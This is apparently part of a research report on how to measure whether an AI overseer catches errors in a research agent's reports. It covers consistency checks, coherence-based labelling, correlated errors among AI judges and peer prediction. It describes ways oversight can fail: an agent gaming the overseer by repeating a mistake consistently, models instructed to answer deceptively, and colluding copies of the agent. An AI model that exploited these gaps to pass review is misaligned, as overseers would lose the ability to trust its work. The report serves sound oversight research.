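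As people discover mistakes made by AI systems, such as OpenAI's sign error, laboratories can copy those too. A laboratory could plant similar errors in sound proofs and carry the consequences through the text, so that the overseer can't find them just by looking for contradictions. This would test whether the overseer catches known kinds of AI mistakes, but not whether it catches those that nobody has noticed yet.

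## Can consistency checks expose an unreliable overseer?

A consistency check tests whether an overseer's answers to related questions fit together as the true answers must. Unlike a planted error, it doesn't require a flaw that someone can create and confirm. If an overseer accepts one report concluding that a training method makes models more honest and another concluding that it does not, we know it has accepted a false conclusion, even if we don't know which one is false.

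Fluri and colleagues put the idea in general form. Researchers look for inputs *x*₁, …, *xₙ* that stand in some relation *P* that people can verify, where *P* guarantees a relation *Q* between the unknown true answers *y*₁, …, *yₙ*:

if *P*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), then *Q*(*y*₁, …, *yₙ*)

If a model's answers are logically inconsistent with each other, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

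### Chess, forecasts and court cases

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues first tried consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling doesn't change the game, so the program should give both versions the same score. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). On 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more large ones than random sampling did. A program can therefore have a low failure rate on random cases but fail much more often on cases chosen to be difficult.

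GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the language models they tested as forecasters, did much worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should have added up to 100%, but they were off by more than 20 points on 11% of question pairs. It also seriously violated Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, on 59% of the questions that tested it. GPT-3.5-turbo's figures were 53% and 69%, so GPT-4 had improved a great deal on the simple negation check but much less on the more complicated Bayes' rule check.

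The legal experiments are closest to testing an overseer, because they concern verdicts that are hard to check. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers also tested a small model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its verdict, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

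### The arbitrage measure

Betting offers a way to measure how bad a contradiction is. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its negation a 50% chance, and is willing to trade at those prices. A bettor sells the forecaster one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, so the forecaster is certain to lose 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution produces all of them.

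Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the bettor's guaranteed profit to score ten kinds of check on the same scale. Their bettor trades in a market whose prices shift with each trade. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

Probabilities of 60% and 50% score about 0.01, the level at which they count a check as failed. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but score about 0.057 because a 1% chance is a very different forecast from an 11% chance.

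In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use fixed prices and limit the bettor's total stake to 1. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single probability. In the example it is 0.05, because moving both forecasts by five percentage points gives 55% and 45%. True probabilities are always coherent, so at least one of the original forecasts must be wrong by at least five points.

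Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, about future stock returns. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. The method also works on questions nobody can score for a long time, and they applied it to stock returns ten years away.

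### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared models' consistency violations with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. In the table, a positive correlation means the more consistent models were also more accurate. The conditional check tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both A and B. The last row uses each model's error rate on MMLU exam questions instead of its consistency violations.

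| Predictor of the Brier score | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, much of the correlation may therefore come from better models being better at most things. The conditional check did well on both sets of questions and looks more promising, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

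Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score across their 15 models. The least coherent model's guaranteed loss was about 100 times that of the most coherent, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training. Consistency may therefore help researchers choose between two overseers, but it doesn't measure either overseer's error rates.

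### Coherent but false

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. No consistency check would catch this forecaster, because the answers all describe one possible world. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, including negation, but fails the other three. The conditional check, for example, catches this forecaster because 50% multiplied by 50% is 25%, not 50%.

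*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why adding checks can't solve this problem. De Finetti's theorem works in both directions, so if a set of probabilities passes every check, some probability distribution fits all of them, and no further coherence test of the same answers can fail. Determining whether that distribution resembles the real world requires other evidence.

If an overseer shares the research agent's mistaken theory of how training shapes a model, its verdicts can be wrong but perfectly consistent. It accepts reports that follow from the theory and rejects those that conflict with it. Planted errors also represent this kind of mistake poorly.

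### Checking the overseer's own verdicts

An overseer can run consistency checks on the research agent and reject a report that contradicts itself. This may improve the overseer's verdicts, but it doesn't measure how good they are. To test the overseer, researchers have to give it related reports and compare its verdicts on them.

| Second report | What the verdicts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Same content, different wording | Both accepted or both rejected |
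| Opposite conclusion | Not both accepted |
| Weaker conclusion from the same argument | Accepted if the stronger one was |
| Same report with a serious flaw added | Not accepted if the original was rejected |

The last row adapts the bail experiment. It lets evaluators use planted flaws even when nobody knows whether the original report was sound, because adding a flaw to a report shouldn't turn a rejection into an acceptance.

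Someone still has to confirm that the two reports are related as the check assumes. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and admit that they may have missed some that changed the meaning. Checking by hand would be much harder for the research agent's report. Mechanical changes, such as renaming variables throughout the code, are safer for the same reason that rotating a chessboard is.

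The overseer also has to judge the two reports separately. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events for a stock in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. An overseer that saw both reports together could likewise make its verdicts consistent, but in practice the reports might arrive months apart.

#### What a violation rate bounds

Suppose researchers collect 500 pairs of reports that reach opposite conclusions, and ask the overseer only whether each conclusion is true. Exactly one conclusion in each pair is false. The overseer accepts both conclusions in 30 pairs, rejects both in 10, and accepts only one in the remaining 460.

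The 30 double acceptances mean the overseer accepted at least 30 of the 500 false conclusions, so its detection rate is at most 94%. The 10 double rejections mean it rejected at least 10 of the 500 true ones, so its false-alarm rate is at least 2%. In the other 460 pairs, it may have accepted the true conclusion every time or the false one every time. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate on these reports could therefore each be anywhere from 2% to 94%.

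Collecting more pairs would not narrow this range if the overseer kept contradicting itself at the same rate. A violation rate sets a maximum on the overseer's accuracy but almost no minimum. Researchers should avoid counting the same mistake more than once, since one wrong verdict can contradict several others.

The calculation changes if rejecting a report means only that the report has not established its conclusion. An overseer can then be right to reject both reports in a pair, so only accepting both counts as a violation. An overseer that rejects everything would therefore pass this check. Researchers could avoid this problem by also asking the overseer for the probability that each conclusion is true.

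### Coherence as a source of labels

Some researchers use coherence more ambitiously, to produce the missing answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a set of examples without any human labels. It looks for labels that a language model can predict from one another. If the labels on a set of mathematical solutions track correctness, for instance, a model that has some grasp of correctness can infer each label from the rest. ICM gives a labelled set *D* the score

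*U*(*D*) = *α* × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The second part is necessary because labelling every solution "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. ICM counts it as a contradiction if two different answers to the same question are both "true".

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape a poor start.

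The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake and reran the experiment with the correct labels removed from the data file. Llama models trained on ICM's labels judged mathematical solutions with 77% accuracy, compared with 78% for models trained on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 91% and 92%. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right 60% of the time, while a model trained on ICM's labels was right 80% of the time, about the same as with correct labels. The blog post result is the most relevant to oversight because the model was much better at the task than the people who might have supervised it.

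ICM's labels may be a poor answer key for the overseer, because ICM finds whatever distinction the model can apply most predictably, which may not be the one people want. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates ICM's score to a more general measure of coherence, in which a system predicts each of its behaviours from the earlier ones. The two measures roughly agree when there are many examples that depend only weakly on each other. Both measure how well the labels fit the model's own expectations, so a high score can't show that those expectations are right.

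#### Three challenges and two hopes

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how such methods perform on less convenient data. Instead of ICM, it uses a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. It also tests methods that search a model's internal activations for a direction separating true statements from false ones, and "easy-to-hard" methods, which train a model on simple questions with known answers in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones.

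*The methods may pick up a feature that stands out more than truth.* Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a remark that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

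*Training examples may be nearly all of one kind.* One task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one (guessing gives 50%). An easy-to-hard method, which did not use those examples, reached 87% with the larger Llama model but 67% with the smaller one.

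*Some questions may have no answer that the model can give.* Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgments, hoping for confident scores on the mathematics and intermediate scores on the politics. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A method whose scores had the same distribution on both would get 50%, and no method without correct labels for the task reached 60%.

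The two possible remedies were to combine many different predictors, in case one of them had found the truth, and to add easy questions with known answers. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. In the test with political statements, only an ensemble of predictors tracked factual accuracy.

The research agent's reports could easily have all three problems. A confident style may stand out more than correctness, most of the reports may be wrong, and some will call a risk "acceptable". Canavan and colleagues found these failures only because they had the correct labels. Without the correct labels, an overseer that agreed with misleading ones would have received an excellent score.

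### Training a system to pass

Consistency checks become less informative once developers use them to improve the system being tested. Fluri and colleagues saw a small sign of this when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations of the negation check fell from 11% to 3%, but violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

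An example helps explain why. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. Changing these forecasts to 55% and 45% makes them consistent, but lowers their combined squared error only from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. Most of the error comes from not knowing whether the event will happen, and making the forecasts consistent doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

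*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to repair the answers of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. The table shows changes relative to the original forecasts, where a lower Brier score is better. "Violations" are cases where the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility don't add up to 100%.

| Repair | Brier score | Violations |
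|---|---|---|
| Model trained on outcomes, consistency and the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the methods removed every consistency violation, but one of those made the forecasts less accurate. Someone choosing by consistency alone would have picked one of these two and missed the most accurate method. That method learned from questions with known outcomes, which an overseer's developers lack. Without the forecaster's reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

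Training a model for accuracy seems less likely to undermine the checks than training it on them directly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model had 15% fewer arbitrage violations after training on forecasting questions, although it became less consistent on negation. As Andrews notes, the training did not target consistency. The reduction in violations is therefore better evidence that the model improved than the same reduction would be after training on the checks.

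Researchers testing an overseer should therefore keep some kinds of check secret from its developers. A violation proves an error even after training, but a low violation rate may show only that the overseer has learned the test. If training rewards the research agent for reports that the overseer accepts, and the overseer rejects reports that contradict themselves, the agent can earn the reward either by correcting the mistake behind a contradiction or by repeating the mistake consistently throughout the report.

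## When does agreement between methods count as evidence?

An overseer that never contradicts itself may still be wrong, so checking its verdict with a different method makes sense. If both methods accept the research agent's report, accepting it seems safer. How much safer depends on their error correlation, which is their tendency to be wrong on the same items.

Suppose two methods answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, like the two annotators in the earlier example, and both are wrong on 1%. So when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time (1/82). More generally, if each method is wrong with probability *e* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both are wrong on a share of questions equal to

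*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

A correlation of 0 between two methods' errors means that an error by one doesn't change the other's chance of being wrong, and a correlation of 1 means that whenever one is wrong, the other is too. When each method is wrong on 10% of questions and the correlation is 0.77, both are wrong on 7.9% of questions and both are right on 87.9%. They are therefore wrong about 8% of the time when they agree, which is hardly better than the 10% error rate of one method alone.

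| Correlation of errors | How often the methods agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 3.3% |
| 0.56 | 92% | 6.6% |
| 0.77 | 96% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

If two equally accurate methods agree on 96% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, each method is right 90% of the time. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would estimate 98%.

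Whether two methods' errors are independent matters most where correct work is rare. If only 2% of reports are correct, and an overseer misjudges 10% of the correct reports and 10% of the wrong ones, only 16% of the reports it accepts are correct. Requiring a second, equally accurate method to accept them too raises that share to 62% if the two methods' errors are independent, but only to 18% if their errors correlate at 0.77 on both correct and wrong reports.

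### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

With at least three methods, researchers can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose methods A, B and C judge the same claims, their errors are independent, and each is as likely to be wrong about a true claim as about a false one. Suppose also that A and B agree on 86% of the claims, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%.

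Write *c* for twice a method's accuracy minus 1, which is 0 for a method that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For any two of these methods, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their values of *c*:

*c*(A) × *c*(B) = 0.72

*c*(A) × *c*(C) = 0.54

*c*(B) × *c*(C) = 0.48

Multiplying 0.72 by 0.54 and dividing by 0.48 gives *c*(A)² = 0.81. So *c*(A) is 0.9, and A is right 95% of the time. The same steps give 90% for B and 80% for C.

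In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method, which lets each judge have different error rates on true and false claims. A common way to run it starts by provisionally accepting the majority verdict on each item and measuring each judge's error rates against those verdicts. It then estimates how likely each item is to be true, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

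Hui and Walter, who worked on medical tests, showed that two methods can be enough if they judge two batches of items. In a batch where a share *w* of the reports is wrong, the probability that both methods reject a report is

*w* × *d*₁ × *d*₂ + (1 − *w*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their detection rates and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false-alarm rates. Each batch yields three such figures (both reject, only one rejects, only the other does), so two batches yield six. There are also six unknowns, namely the four error rates and the share of wrong reports in each batch.

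*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists this approach's assumptions. The batches must contain different shares of wrong items, each method must have the same error rates in both batches, and the methods must be independent once we know whether an item is right or wrong. A laboratory could use reports from an older research agent as one batch and reports from a newer agent as the other. Their shares of wrong reports would probably differ, but the newer agent's errors may also be harder to find, in which case each method's detection rate would differ between the batches.

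#### What shared errors do to the estimates

Shared errors can make the most independent method look like the worst. In the example with three methods, suppose B and C are wrong together on 7% of claims instead of 2%. Each is as accurate as before, but they now agree on 84% of claims. The formulas then estimate accuracy at 88% for A, 98% for B and 86% for C. A is still the most accurate of the three, but the formulas penalize it for disagreeing with the mistakes that B and C share.

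*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in simulated data on four similar blood tests and a fifth test of a different kind, which correctly cleared 99% of uninfected people. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients. An analysis that assumed the tests' errors were independent underestimated how well the fifth test cleared uninfected people, presumably because it counted some infected patients caught only by that test as false alarms. Its 95% interval for that figure contained the true value in only 8% of the simulations, compared with 97% when the analysis allowed for shared errors. Treating the fifth test as perfect was worse than assuming independence, because it never gave an interval containing the true value.

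Keddie and colleagues could allow for shared errors because the fifth test did not share them. If every method makes the same mistake, their verdicts contain nothing that could correct it. The calculation only sorts items into the two groups that best explain the votes, and someone still has to decide which group is correct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's method to AI judges, makes this choice by majority vote. It also notes that measured disagreement is zero whether a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

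### How often do AI systems make the same mistakes?

An overseer could ask several models from different companies the same question, hoping that they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens, using more than 350 models. On one set of four-option exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they had different developers and architectures.

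Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure called CAPA. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement measure CAPA is 0 when two models agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups.

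The pattern holds for at least some newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was wrong about 8% of the time on a standard set of 400 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At those rates, two of these judges would be wrong about 5% of the time when they agree, compared with 0.75% if their errors were independent. Small open models were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models.

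*Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes that as models become more capable, their individual errors decline faster than their shared errors. Suppose two models both get the same 3% of questions wrong however capable they become, and each independently gets 20% of the remaining questions wrong. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.1. If the 20% falls to 2%, the correlation rises to about 0.6. Their agreement is still more trustworthy than before, because the error rate when they agree falls from 10% to 3%. But a single model is now wrong only 5% of the time, so the second opinion adds much less.

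#### What is a panel of judges worth?

Researchers often express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this measure to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. All nine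 were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected fewer than one. Dawid and Skene's method and another way of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

The effective number summarises only pairs of judges, so it can miss how often all the judges fail at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of items, and every pair is wrong together on 1%, as independence predicts. All three could still be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of items, whereas full independence predicts 0.1%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. No vote among the models could produce the right answer on those problems. With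 only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

A mistake in the answer key also looks like an error that every model shares. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on estimation questions. The errors of its 15 small models had a correlation of about 0.65 on the paper's more robust measures. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as doubtful, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

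#### The forecasting figure

The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions that had already resolved. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. All forecasters face the same outcome, so their errors correlate even if they have no mistake in common. For example, if two people independently pick random numbers between 40% and 60% as forecasts of events that happen half the time, their errors have a correlation of about 0.99.

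The 0.77 therefore does not measure how often the models are wrong together, and the 8% calculated from it is an illustration rather than a finding about these models. Spiro's result is compatible with substantial shared error, but the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured is better evidence about an overseer that gives yes-or-no verdicts.

#### When the overseer agrees with the agent

When an overseer accepts a system's work, the two are agreeing. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. Kim and colleagues used models' own answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their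 correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. An overseer that checks the research agent's report against its own answers could have both problems.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is meant to give systems an incentive to be honest, and it doesn't assume that agreement shows accuracy. Economists developed it for surveys and other settings where nobody can check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, tries to predict each answer. An answer scores well if seeing it helps the separate model predict the others.

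If *A*ₛ is the answer being scored, *A*ₜ is an answer to be predicted and *P*ⱼ is the probability given by predictor *j*, the score is

sum over all *t* and *j* of [log *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ)]

Suppose a predictor gives another model's answer a 10% probability at first and 30% after reading the answer being scored. That adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the score. If the probability instead drops to 5%, the score falls by about 0.7. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, so an informed answer helps predict uninformed ones.

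The main theorem assumes that all participants and predictors have the same prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. In that case, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, so nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since people have different experiences and developers train models on different data. Their second theorem instead assumes many participants and predictors, whose priors all come from the same population and do not differ too much. Honesty is then very probably close to an equilibrium, meaning that lying could bring at most a small gain. Lowering the limit on that gain requires more participants and predictors.

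#### Weaker predictors, better detection

Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer deceptively and others to answer honestly, then tested whether peer prediction scores could tell them apart. The predictors ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the answering models went up to 27 billion. Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the answering models were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. When models of similar size to the predictors judged the answers directly, they did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times larger.

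Their explanation is that a strong predictor can work out the likely answers alone, so another model's answer makes little difference to it. A weak predictor has to rely on that answer, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one harms it more. They also trained a model to deceive, then retrained it with scores from the smallest predictor. The retraining restored most of the accuracy the model had lost.

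These results are less encouraging if the aim is to find correct answers. Scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the predictor had 0.5 billion parameters, but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model judging answers directly reached 0.24. So peer prediction may help most when no capable judge is available, but someone has to choose a suitable predictor, and Qiu and colleagues suggest doing that on tasks with known answers. The scores also only rank answers, so they might show that one of the research agent's reports is better than another without showing whether either is correct.

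#### Truth or common belief?

"Honest" in the theorems means that participants report what they believe. If all the research agents hold the same mistaken theory of how training shapes a model, each can report it honestly, and each report will help predict the others. The score does not distinguish this case from one in which they are all right. It rewards information about what other participants will say, which is evidence of the truth only when the truth is the main reason their answers are similar.

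The theorem also allows ties. If every participant reversed every yes-or-no answer and the predictors expected this, the answers would predict each other just as well. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity, which users resolve by trusting the majority.

In tests of peer prediction with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or more were. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Peer prediction is therefore more than a majority vote, but its results depend on who takes part. Qiu and colleagues describe protection against participants who collude as an unsolved problem, which is serious for an overseer if the participants are copies of the research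 agent.

The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 on general knowledge. One would expect a negative correlation if popular misconceptions were easier to predict than the truth, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### Making methods more independent

Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent in tests by Hossain and colleagues. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models from the same company. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, but the small models made so many errors that the combined panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone.

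Methods that rely on different evidence are more promising. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep and goats, does not assume that two of the tests are independent of each other, because both measure the same biological process. It does treat them as independent of tests that detect the bacterium or its DNA. By the same reasoning, two AI reviewers that read the same text are closer to one test than to two.

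For the research agent's report, a laboratory could combine a proof check in Lean, a replication with newly written code and human review. These methods can support each other only if they test the same claim. A correct proof in chapter 2 is not evidence for the results replicated in chapter 5, or the reverse. But if the report claims that a training method always settles on honest behaviour, the laboratory can check a proof of that claim and also train models to see whether it happens.

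| Flaw behind a false claim | Proof check | Replication with new code | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False step in the proof | Catches it | May reveal it | May miss it |
| Bug in the agent's simulation | Does not cover it | Likely to reveal it | May miss it |
| Persuasive but wrong interpretation | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | May be misled |
| "Honesty" defined in a way that misses some lies | Passes it | Passes it | May notice it |

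The last row is the dangerous one because the proof and the replication both take their definition from the report. Suppose each of the three methods passes 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, only 0.8% of false claims would pass all three. But if 5% of false claims rest on a definition that none of the methods tests, about 5.4% pass all three. Adding a fourth method that uses the same definition lowers that only to 5.1%. The same arithmetic applies to research findings that share an assumption. A better fourth method would be to have people who have not seen the report write their own definition and test the claim against it.

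The people who rerun the simulation should work from the written description without seeing the agent's code or results, and reviewers should record their verdicts before learning anyone else's. Asking for answers that can be wrong in many ways also helps. Two teams who make unrelated mistakes in a simulation are unlikely to get the same wrong number to three digits, but two reviewers who wrongly accept a report always give the same wrong answer. Requiring every method to accept a report can raise the detection rate, but it then usually raises the false-alarm rate too, so a laboratory has to measure both.

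#### Are people independent of AI systems?

Kohli's data give some support for including people, since the human annotators had an effective number of about 5.8, compared with 2.2 for the AI judges. But the annotators' majority answers also defined which answers were correct, which may favour the annotators.

Spiro gives a reason to be cautious about agreement between humans and AI models. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters and the AI models tended to overestimate or underestimate on much the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. But the correlation rests on only five topics, and the match disappeared in later questions. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters had started copying AI systems' mistakes, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The risk of shared mistakes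 would be more obvious if reviewers all consulted the same AI assistant about the research agent's report.

### Testing for independence

The most direct way to test whether methods fail independently is to run them on surrogate tasks or planted errors and count how often they fail together. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this, but a set that is too small can't separate independent failures from correlated ones. If two methods each miss 10% of errors, both would be expected to miss the same error in about one of 100 wrong reports if their failures are independent, and in about three if the correlation is 0.2. Chance could easily produce that difference.

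Two independent methods that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%. To confirm that figure, a laboratory still needs about 300 wrong reports, none of them missed by both methods, which is as many as it would need to confirm 99% for a single overseer. Using two methods therefore saves testing work only if the laboratory assumes independence without testing it. Pooling can help in practice, as it did in Litvak's study, though all the AI reviewers there missed the same seven planted errors.

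Some items are hard for everyone, so researchers may also want to know whether methods share errors for other reasons. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same group. This kept the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the correlation. This test helps find the cause of shared errors, but for someone relying on an acceptance, a joint failure is equally harmful whether it comes from difficulty or from similar training.

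*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question with how often other models' wrong answers to it coincide. This can reveal a pair whose errors are unusually alike, but a pair with an ordinary score may still share many errors if all the models do.

Researchers can partly test whether methods err independently without knowing any correct answers. They fit a model that assumes independence and compare its predicted patterns of agreement with the observed ones. Keddie and colleagues did this for 320 patients who had each taken five tests for a bacterial infection. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, but the independence model predicted only 49. A model that allowed four of the tests to share errors predicted 65. This check needs at least four methods, because with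 three the model has as many unknowns as there are figures to fit. It also can't detect an error that every method makes every time, because the results look the same as when every method is correct.

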